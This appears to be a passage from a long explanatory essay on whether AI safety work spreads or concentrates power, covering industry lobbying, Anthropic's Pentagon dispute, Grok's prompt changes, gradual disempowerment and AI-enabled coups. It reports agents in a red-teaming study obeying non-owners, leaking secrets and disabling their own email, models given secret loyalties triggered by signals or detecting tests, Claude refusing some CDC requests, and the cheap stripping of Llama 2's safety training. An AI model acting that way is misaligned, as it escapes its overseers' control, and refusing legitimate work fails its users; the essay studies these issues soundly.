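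Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state elections, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta's purpose was partly to counter state regulation of AI. Including Meta's money, the side that wanted lighter rules had about $190 million, while the side that wanted stricter rules had $80 million.

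This is strong evidence against a common plan. It also shows that the public warnings of a company's leaders may not match their political donations. Altman signed the 2023 statement about extinction, yet Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to the network that attacked Bores. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), OpenAI says it is independent of that network, although its head of global policy reportedly helped to conceive it. *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, cites a *New York Times* report that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million in September.

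Anthropic may be spending money to support strict rules because it fears the technology, or because it already does what the rules would require and its rivals don't. Its position on a rule that would burden it more than its rivals, such as the ceiling in the example above, would distinguish between these motives.

Companies have also had more success weakening rules than writing strict ones to keep out competitors. In May 2026 President Trump was about to sign an order that would have let the government examine powerful models for 90 days. He put it off after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to a consultant cited by PPC Land. The order he signed in June allowed 30 days, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it.

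On 29 September, less than three weeks after Amodei's first essay, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company is supposed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains.

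In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies examines the pact's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" introduce the controls, and a government lawyer would strike out both words because they make a breach impossible to prove. In a later sentence, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the companies say more firmly that they are "committed to doing this", but they face no penalty if they don't. They also promise to meet regularly to set safety standards.

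The accord does not keep newcomers out of the market, so it is a poor example of rules that crush small rivals. Stoller's objection that the builders of AI should not decide how to govern it fits the accord much better. The companies got a ceremony at the White House and a forum to agree on their own standards, and they took on no new legal duties.

Anthropic's own history shows that voluntary promises may be unreliable. Semafor reported that in February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Karpf could cite this as a commitment that lasted only until it became inconvenient. Amodei could reply that no company can realistically stop alone, so the law has to stop them all. Both arguments would favor a law over the accord.

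Lobbying disclosures and successive drafts of the same bill would help settle the question. If Anthropic supports strict rules in public while its lobbyists ask for exemptions in private, the charge of regulatory capture will be hard to dismiss. The companies' comments on a single clause, such as the length of a government review, would be better evidence than their essays.

### The race between states

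Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that AI could soon wipe out humanity, argues that the warnings backfired because governments heard that AI would be immensely powerful and wanted it for themselves. On this view, safety researchers helped create the race they now warn about.

By 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning about artificial general intelligence. That year, Sam Altman credited him with doing more than anyone else to speed up work on it, because he had interested people in the subject and helped DeepMind get funding.

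The evidence about governments is less clear. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins". On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed. Bostrom had made "superintelligence" famous as the name of a danger, but the White House was now using it to celebrate American leadership. This change in use is close to a direct example of what Marcus argues.

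But states wanted AI before most politicians had heard of the danger. China published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said the same year that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and well before the public letters of 2023. Military planners could see the technology's uses without warnings like Nick Bostrom's, though such warnings may have strengthened states' existing desire for it.

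Amodei's warnings also contain an argument for racing. He says that the United States can slow down without losing its lead, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that America should keep its controls on exports to China. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his September proposal an attempt to hold back China's development and exclude it from AI governance. That reaction was predictable, whatever Amodei intended. A Chinese official who reads that AI could be decisive and that America should stay ahead has little reason to slow down.

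Warnings can also lead rivals to negotiate. In September 2026 the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. Neither government would have much use for a hotline if it thought the other's systems were harmless.

The order of events recorded in government archives could show which effect was larger. Officials have to justify requests for money, so their budget requests and internal memos would show whether they cited the warnings or only what another country had built. Most of those papers are secret, and historians may have to wait decades to read them.

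## Whether solving alignment would spread power or concentrate it

The critics' sharpest objection to AI safety is that success in alignment could make domination worse. Alignment research tries to make systems do what someone intends, and a system that reliably does what its owner wants makes the owner stronger. A government that wants AI to strengthen itself wants AI that follows orders, and so does a company that sells AI. A perfectly obedient version of Rotterdam's model would still have helped the fraud investigators rather than the people on welfare.

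In a 2020 article for *Nature*, Pratyusha Kalluri, who later co-wrote the study of computer vision and surveillance patents, posed the critics' best-known question, which is how a system shifts power. She told researchers to ask this instead of whether a system is "fair" or "good", because she thought those words were so loose that almost any system could qualify. In her view, the field mostly supplies information to people who make decisions and rarely helps the people affected by those decisions to investigate a system, contest it or get rid of it. Her question applies to alignment even if everyone involved means well, because the answer depends on who can do more than before and who can no longer refuse.

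### Four kinds of obedience

An aligned system has to follow somebody's intentions, and several people may have a claim to its obedience. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's owner, who sets it up and controls its permissions, from its provider, the company that supplies the model. The provider shapes the agent through training, and the owner through written instructions. The paper calls everyone else who deals with the agent a non-owner.

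For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make AI agents misbehave. Some agents obeyed non-owners or disclosed sensitive information. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret without checking that the secret was gone. Because the researchers were looking for failures, their cases do not show how common failures are. But current agents do not reliably obey their owners, and the critics' objection is about what would happen if they did.

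Suppose a mayor asks an agent for a list of everyone who attended a protest against her. The answer depends on whom the agent obeys:

| The agent obeys | What happens to the request | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| Its user | The mayor gets her list | Whoever can afford the most agents |
| Its developer | The company's policy decides | The company |
| The law | She gets the list if the law allows it | Whoever makes and interprets the law |
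| Some account of shared values | She gets the list unless the account forbids it | Whoever writes the account |

Obedience to the user favors whoever can afford more agents, though it sounds the most democratic because the protesters could use agents to investigate the mayor. If the city has 50 staff and the protesters have 20 volunteers, the city can do 2.5 times as much work. If the city then buys 1,000 agents and the protesters buy 10, and each agent does as much work as a person, the ratio becomes 1,050 to 30, or 35 to 1. The protesters can still do more than before, and even one agent might find a document that ends the mayor's career.

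An AI that obeyed the law would protect people only as well as the law does, and a dictator can write laws. An alternative is to align AI with values that people share. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued in 2020 that because people disagree about morality, developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. Anthropic tried something like this in 2023, when it trained a model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write, but the company chose which country the participants came from, what procedure they followed and what to do with the result.

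### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer and a powerful customer may both claim the right to decide how an AI is used. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

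On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company three days to agree or be labelled a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. This second threat implied that Claude was essential to the military, even though the first implied that it was a danger. Anthropic refused, and more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

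Anthropic had little power to enforce the two limits it had set, because they were terms in a contract and the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Training creates a different kind of limit, because a model may refuse a task whatever the contract says. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to change that.

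Courts have ruled differently on whether the government could punish Anthropic for refusing. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could choose any supplier but had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. The majority said that a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority relied partly on Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude. On this reasoning, the military has a reason to exclude a developer that trains a model to refuse some orders.

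Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

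The Pentagon's argument is stronger than its conduct. The Pentagon argues that private companies should not be able to constrain military action, according to Arab News' *US judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting*. A critic of corporate power might agree, since nobody elected Anthropic. The Justice Department also warned that the restrictions could disable military systems during an operation. But the standard of "all lawful uses" leaves the Pentagon to judge, often in secret, what the law allows. Amodei had told officials that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

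Kalluri's question draws attention to people whom neither side represented. MeriTalk reports that when the appeals court refused in April to suspend the label, it weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI. That comparison leaves out the people the military might watch. Anthropic's limit on surveillance would have protected Americans but no one else. The company's refusal did put a second decision-maker between the state and those uses of Claude, but that is a weak check if the state can buy another model.

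### Grok's political answers

Developers can also change what a model tells the public. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers questions on Elon Musk's social network X. In February 2025 users discovered that its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model, told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and started publishing its prompts.

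In June Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer a "major fail" and said he was working on it. In early July xAI told Grok to assume that the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as it could support them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed old instructions that a software update had brought back.

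The *New York Times* put 41 political questions to several versions of Grok. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. Musk could therefore influence the answers but not set them precisely.

xAI set Grok's limits, and its owner could publicly demand changes. Users could give Grok different instructions in their own conversations or stop using it, but they had no vote on what it told everyone else. A Turkish court did overrule xAI in July by blocking some of Grok's posts, after Grok had insulted President Erdoğan. That gave some power to a state, though hardly to the public.

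The June answer is one of the critics' best examples, because Grok contradicted its owner, Musk. A version aligned perfectly with his wishes would not have done so, which means poor alignment can protect the public from an owner. But poor control also produced the praise for Hitler, which helped neither xAI nor anyone reading it. People who rely on poor alignment for protection cannot choose which instructions the model will fail to follow.

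### When institutions stop needing people

Some safety researchers study power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without any machine seizing it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these institutions need human work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that need would disappear. Firms and governments that keep people in charge would then lose to competitors that let AI make the decisions.

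Companies produce what people want because people earn money and spend it. American workers receive about 60 percent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI earns the money instead, companies will produce more of what its owners want, or of what the AI wants if it eventually controls the money. Kulveit and colleagues give a simplified model in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before machines can do every task. People could therefore feel better off for years while this shift was under way.

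The state could also come to depend less on workers. Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 in revenue from taxing workers. If a tenth of them strike, it loses $8. If AI companies later provide $95 of every $100 and workers provide the other $5, the same strike costs the government 50 cents. The workers can still vote, but they have lost much of their other leverage. Police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with obedient machines would need fewer of them.

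Kulveit and colleagues compare this government with "rentier states", which live on income from sources such as oil and depend less on their citizens' taxes. Norway complicates the comparison because it grew rich from oil and remained a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to staff its offices and pay taxes. Norway's example may show that strong institutions can survive when a government loses one reason to depend on its citizens, but it is no guide to what would happen if a government no longer needed people for anything.

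The losses can also spread from one institution to another. A government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would keep people fed. But people who depend on the state have less power to oppose it, so the payment replaces an economic problem with a political one. Companies could also use their profits to influence the government and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues agree with the critics that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, because people as a whole could lose influence even if each system did exactly what its owner asked. They differ from the critics about the starting point, calling today's institutions "fairly aligned" with human preferences, though they say in a footnote that they are not judging whether those institutions are just. The institutions may not be aligned with the preferences of everyone they affect, such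 as the families whom Indiana cut off from welfare.

McQuillan and Crawford expect AI to keep the present owners in power, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think even the owners could eventually lose control, because AI would make decisions too fast and on too large a scale for them to supervise. For example, an investor who must let AI manage a fund to keep up with rivals may still be rich but no longer makes many of the decisions.

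Their account depends on AI improving until it can replace people in most roles. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while companies still needed many workers, those workers would keep some bargaining power.

### Coups with fewer people

"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, is about a faster way for a few people to take power. Today, even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and they can refuse. The paper describes three ways advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace those people with loyal AI systems. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which those models might pass on to later ones they helped build. Or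 a small group could keep the best systems for itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons that nobody else could match.

A calculation shows why replacing people matters. Suppose a coup needs 100 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing or warning someone. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 cooperate is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 percent. If 100 copies of one model do the work instead, and the copies always make the same choice, a 5 percent chance of refusal leaves the plotters with a 95 percent chance of full cooperation. Real soldiers influence each other, which is one reason coups sometimes succeed, and a plot may survive a few refusals. The copies could also all refuse. Training a model to refuse to help with a coup could therefore be a strong protection, as long as the plotters could not retrain it.

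The safety argument about coups is the one closest to the "aligned with whom" objection, because the danger it describes comes from AI that obeys. The Department of Government Efficiency's use of a language model to review contracts was a small, early example, although the department worked for an elected president, whereas a coup breaks the rules. Davidson and his co-authors mainly want to protect existing checks on power. Critics reply that a welfare office or a company can dominate people without breaking any of those rules.

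Preventing coups and preventing loss of control over AI require some of the same measures. A leader who replaces officials with AI also removes people who could have noticed the AI pursuing its own goal. However, making AI more loyal to its owner could reduce the risk of an AI takeover while making it easier for the owner to seize power.

### When ordinary harms add up

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) comes closer to the critics' subject matter. Most writers on existential risk describe what she calls a decisive catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system suddenly overpowering humanity. She argues that smaller harms could also accumulate until a modest shock caused a collapse from which civilisation could not recover.

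In her account, a small failure, such as an error in one model, spreads to other systems that depend on it. They make the error worse or send it back through a feedback loop. As this happens in many places, institutions lose their ability to cope, until a shock they would once have survived brings them down.

Suppose a society can survive a crisis of size 100. Each year, new harms reduce that capacity by 6 points and repairs restore 4. After 30 years, the society can survive only a crisis of size 40, so a power failure of size 50 would destroy it. If repairs restored 6 points a year, the society would never weaken. This example simplifies Kasirzadeh's argument, in which the harms also make each other worse. In one of her examples, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.

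In her main scenario, set in 2040, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For example, people who trust nothing they read are unlikely to agree on a response to unemployment.

Kasirzadeh wants to reconcile the critics' research with research on existential risk, because the catastrophe she describes begins with harms that the critics already study. On her account, a government that reduced manipulation and surveillance would also reduce existential risk. But her scenario illustrates how a collapse could happen and does not show that one is likely. She does not say how to measure the thresholds for collapse, so nobody can tell how close a society is to one. Showing that a collapse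 would be permanent is harder still, because countries have recovered from wars and depressions.

Critics such as Mühlhoff and McQuillan think discrimination and surveillance are wrong whether or not civilisation collapses, and an unjust society can be very stable. Rotterdam could have gone on ranking people on welfare for a century without endangering humanity, so someone who objected to the ranking only because it might lead to collapse would have no reason to stop it. The three safety accounts are mostly about the risk that AI will break or hollow out institutions that still protect people, whereas critics fear that existing institutions will keep doing what they do now with better tools.

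### A system that serves nobody

Safety researchers reply that a system nobody can control serves nobody, including the people the critics want to protect. A public hospital, a trade union or a Māori broadcaster would need a powerful AI system to follow instructions in order to use it for good purposes. People can vote out a government or break up a company, but they may have no remedy against machines that no longer respond to them. On this view, fair use requires alignment, though alignment does not guarantee fair use.

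The reply is correct if someone will build the powerful system anyway, but critics can answer that companies are more willing to build and sell AI when they think they can control it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped invent, provides evidence for this. In 2022 OpenAI reported that its raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The same kind of training helped make ChatGPT successful. Christiano argued in 2023 that the research had still done more good than harm, partly because companies would have found other ways to make their models useful.

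Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose that, without alignment research, a powerful system would have a 20 percent chance of taking over and a 5 percent chance of helping a small group to seize power. With the research, those chances become 5 percent and 15 percent. The total falls from 25 to 20 percent, so the research helps if companies will build the system whatever happens. But suppose it also raises the chance that they build the system at all from 50 to 90 percent. The overall danger then rises:

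0.5 × 25% = 12.5% without the research
0.9 × 20% = 18% with it

A safety researcher could reject the 50 percent figure because the race between companies and states suggests they would build the system either way. A critic could object that the calculation counts only a seizure of power as a disaster and leaves out lawful domination. Both would have to explain what they expect alignment research to change besides the model's behaviour.

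Sharma and Monalisa, writing in the *Indian Express*, treat who controls the companies now building AI as the first question. They warn that governments increasingly depend on private systems that citizens cannot see into. Their point stands even if loss of control is a real danger. A company that could accidentally build an uncontrollable system already has too much power, because it can impose that risk on people who never agreed to it.

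### Ownership, access and refusal

Better alignment could spread power in some places and concentrate it in others, and evidence about three things would help settle which it does. The first is ownership, which includes who receives the profits and who can remove the people in charge. Companies' share of AI computing power had already doubled to 80 percent by 2025, before anyone had reliable alignment. If that share kept rising as systems became more obedient, and workers' share of national income fell, the critics' prediction that alignment concentrates power would look right. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also measuring how many major business decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. If those figures rose until owners could no longer explain their own companies' decisions, the owners would be losing power too.

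Access is easier to measure from month to month. Researchers could record how long each company uses its best model before outsiders can, and who gets it early. Insiders would have little time to build an advantage in a few weeks, but they might build a large one in a year. Wide access is not enough to spread power, though, if one customer can run a million copies and another can run ten. A restriction is also not always evidence of a plan to keep power, because a model that helps with cyberattacks may be dangerous if everyone can use it.

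The most direct test of whether a model favours its developer would be to give it the same illegal order hundreds of times, changing only the name of the person giving it. If the model helped an ordinary user 2 percent of the time and its developer's chief executive 40 percent of the time, the difference would show that its loyalty to the developer outweighed its adherence to the law. Finding no difference would be less informative, because a secret loyalty might appear only after a particular signal, and models can sometimes detect tests. Investigators would also need to examine the training data and find out who could change the model after training.

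If Anthropic finally wins its case and other suppliers then set their own limits, aligned models could give the state several separate checks to get past. If Anthropic loses and every supplier accepts "all lawful uses", a more obedient model will mostly add to the power of whoever decides what is lawful. The people a model watches or scores also need to be able to refuse, and neither result would show whether they can. To find out, researchers would have to follow people who object and record how many get a decision changed and how many lose a job, a benefit or a contract for trying.

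## What each side would do about AI

Critics and safety researchers both have programmes for governing AI, but they disagree about who should have the power to shut systems down and which things that power should be used on. A claimant who objects to a risk score, for example, needs someone with the power to stop its use.

| Measure | Mainly proposed by | Who acts | On what | What gives it force |
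|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's council | Critics | Workers, patients, parents | AI in one workplace or service | Refusal to cooperate |
| Ban on a use | Critics | Legislators | Buyers such as police forces | Courts and fines |
| Data-centre moratorium | Critics | Towns, then Congress | Buildings and power supplies | Planning permission |
| Tax on AI wealth | Critics | Congress | Shareholders | Tax law |
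| Testing and audits | Safety researchers | Outside evaluators | The most capable models | A legal duty to let them in |
| Licence | Safety researchers | A regulator | Training or release | Closure, fines or prison |
| Negotiated slowdown | Safety researchers | Governments | All leading developers | Inspection by rivals |

### Councils and refusal

In *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI*, McQuillan wants workers' and people's councils to question AI, drawing on their own knowledge of how work gets done. Elsewhere, McQuillan suggests that a union branch, a parent-teacher association or an activist group could become such a council. A council at a school might ask how marking software changes relations between teachers and pupils, and then decide not to use it.

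McQuillan calls the wider aim "decomputing". It means refusing to depend on huge infrastructure, making decisions together instead of automating them, and sharing resources as a commons. Building European AI to avoid relying on American companies would not count as decomputing, because he thinks such "digital sovereignty" helps technofascism.

One of his models is Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer whose workers drew up a plan in the 1970s to switch from arms to kidney machines, wind turbines and hybrid vehicles. Management rejected the plan, and the workers could not carry it out because they did not own the factories. Workers at the GKN axle factory in Florence went further, occupying the building and raising money to make cargo bikes and solar panels. A hospital council in Leeds could not occupy the data centre that runs its software, because the data centre is in the United States.

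Refusal works best when the people refusing can withhold something their employer needs. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. In 2018, Google's employees persuaded the company not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, but they had less leverage over the Pentagon, which carried on with other suppliers.

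### Bans, coalitions and community systems

In *Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute in New York, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) rely more on unions and legislators. They think people should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. They want to campaign on the harm AI does to working people, organise workers, pass strict rules, connect campaigns that deal with separate parts of the supply chain, and support innovation that isn't centred on AI. The rules would ban the most harmful uses and stop companies from evaluating themselves.

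AI Now Institute's *AI Regulation*, a guide to what states and regions can do, also recommends such bans. They are easier to enforce than a fairness standard because an inspector only has to show that an office uses the system, not measure its error rates. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019. According to the *Washington Post*, officers later got around the ban by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them, so even a simple rule can fail if it covers only one city.

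In July 2025 more than 90 organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan in response to President Trump's AI plan. They included Timnit Gebru's institute DAIR, large unions and Memphis Community Against Pollution. The AI Now Institute's announcement says the people most affected must help decide where AI is used, and may decide that some of it is "never used at all". Because it leaves the concrete policies to the members, a teachers' union and a clean-air group can easily sign the same document, but it doesn't give legislators a bill to vote on.

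Some critics also want to build alternatives. Asmelash Teka Hadgu, a researcher at DAIR, co-founded Lesan, which makes translation software for Tigrinya and Amharic, and Te Hiku Media has done similar work for Māori. Internet Policy Review's *AI as commons* argues for open models and direct public funding for communities that maintain tools people use. Such projects can serve speakers whom large companies neglect, but they do little to restrain those companies.

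### Data centres and taxes

A data centre is one part of the AI industry that a town can refuse. Residents have protested against proposed centres in El Paso, Texas, and Festus, Missouri. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) supports a moratorium as a way to force democratic control over AI, rather than as the end goal.

Separate local campaigns may only move a data center to another town. Suppose a company has ten possible sites, and each town decides independently, with a 70 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. Even if each town has a 95 percent chance of refusing, the company still has a 40 percent chance of finding a site. The town that accepts will often be the one that most needs the tax revenue. Delay still costs the company money, though, and Brennan and colleagues argued in 2025 that the industry was financially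 weaker than it looked.

A national law could leave companies no alternative sites for AI data centres within the United States. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop the building and upgrading of these centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* lists conditions that include union labour on construction sites and protection from higher electricity bills. PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction* reports that the government would also have to approve AI products before release, and that the bill would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without similar protections.

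The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, replied that data centres supported 4.7 million American jobs in 2023, a figure that can include jobs far from any data centre. Senator Mark Warner said a moratorium "simply means China is going to move quicker", according to the newsletter Progressives for AI. The export ban partly addresses his objection, because companies could not ship American chips to a country with weaker rules, but China also makes its own chips.

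A freeze could also help some of the companies it was meant to restrain. Existing data centres would keep running, and nobody could build new ones to compete with them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could then charge more for the computing power they already own.

Taxes would target the profits instead. The economist Kaushik Basu proposes taxing the wealth that AI concentrates, in a column for Mint. In June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill for a public investment fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. If the tax took 10 percent of companies worth $4 trillion and the fund earned 4 percent a year, it would produce $16 billion a year, or about $47 for each American. If the government took shares instead of cash, it would also gain votes at company meetings. But the public would then own part of the industry, so every slowdown would reduce the value of its fund.

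### Tests, licences and a slowdown

Safety researchers concentrate on the few companies that can train the most powerful models. Testing before release can keep a dangerous product off the market, but it would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Audits can cover what a company does internally. A licence goes further by requiring the company to show that a model is safe enough before going ahead. Without a licensing requirement, a regulator usually has to show that the model is dangerous in order to stop it.

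Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one of the strictest versions in September 2026. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), their bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Some violations could carry 20 years in prison.

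The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A court would have to decide which abilities count, since current models beat most people at mathematics but still fail at many ordinary jobs. Nobody can test whether a model could destroy or disempower humanity until someone has trained it, so a regulator would need a warning sign it could measure earlier, such as how much computing power a company uses.

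Many people inside AI companies want the option of slowing down. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of July 2026, 1,171 employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement does not call for a pause and that its signatories disagree. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than panic. In a comment included in *Pacing the Frontier*, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, says he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

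Antitrust law makes that difficult, because it may treat rivals who agree to hold back their products as a cartel. Sam Altman, who did not sign, said a slowdown must not feel like regulatory capture or "collusion among the frontier labs", according to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026).

According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026), governments negotiating an agreement between countries to slow AI development would have to settle what triggers the slowdown, who certifies that everyone is complying, and when the limits end. It adds that training runs are hard to monitor across borders.

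Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check them in "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (2023). Specialised chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors would then compare the snapshots with the developer's account of its work. Suppose a company secretly uses 10 percent of its chips for a forbidden run. Inspectors who examine 30 chips at random will find at least one of them with probability

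1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

If a training run uses only 1 percent of the chips, inspectors need to examine about 300 chips for a 95 percent chance of finding one it used. They can't sample chips they don't know about, so Shavit's scheme also requires governments to track who buys chips.

On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and a possible UN institution to verify compliance. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power, have not agreed to anything similar.

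### Where the programmes collide

Critics worry about licensing because it gives the state and the largest companies a joint say over who may build AI. A regulator also needs experts, many of whom have worked for the companies it would license. As with audit costs, an exemption for smaller models would protect Lesan or a university but not a company trying to overtake OpenAI.

Open release raises the opposite worry, that a company can't take back copies of a model once it has published it. If the company runs the model on its own computers instead, it can cut off a customer who misuses it. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Llama 2, an open model made by Meta, for less than $200. A Tigrinya translator doesn't pose this kind of risk, so the conflict is mainly about the most capable models. Critics also disagree among themselves about openness, since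 Te Hiku refused to share its recordings freely.

Monitoring computing power would extend state surveillance to more people, though not many at first. California's SB 53 applies to models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations. Even 100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about 79 years to reach that figure, so inspectors could ignore hobbyists and most universities.

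That would change as training became more efficient. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. If it fell to a third each year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 4 × 10²³ after five years, and 100 chips could train it in four months. A government that still wanted to catch every such model would have to watch far smaller users, including people with good reasons to hide from it.

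### Who has joined whom

Garrison Lovely, a journalist, made a left-wing case for taking loss of control seriously in "Can Humanity Survive AI?", published in *Jacobin* in 2024. Lovely argues that an obedient machine that could do any job would be an employer's ideal worker, because it would need no wages or rest and could not join a union. Companies therefore race to build it, keeping the profit but exposing everyone to the danger. Lovely adds that switching off such a system would soon be like unplugging the New York Stock Exchange, because it would be so valuable.

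In a hypothetical case, a new model would earn a company $10 billion but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing the world $100 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion, ten times the profit. But a company worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $0.5 billion and it has a financial incentive to release the model.

Motives other than profit can have the same effect. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it built biological weapons and concealed a 1979 anthrax leak that killed at least 60 people. The philosopher David Chalmers told Lovely that socialist societies would also face strong pressure to build advanced AI. Lovely replies that governments have to weigh growth and military strength against stability and public support, whereas companies have fewer reasons to hold back. That reply is plausible for a democracy in peacetime,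 but less so for a state that thinks its rival is about to win.

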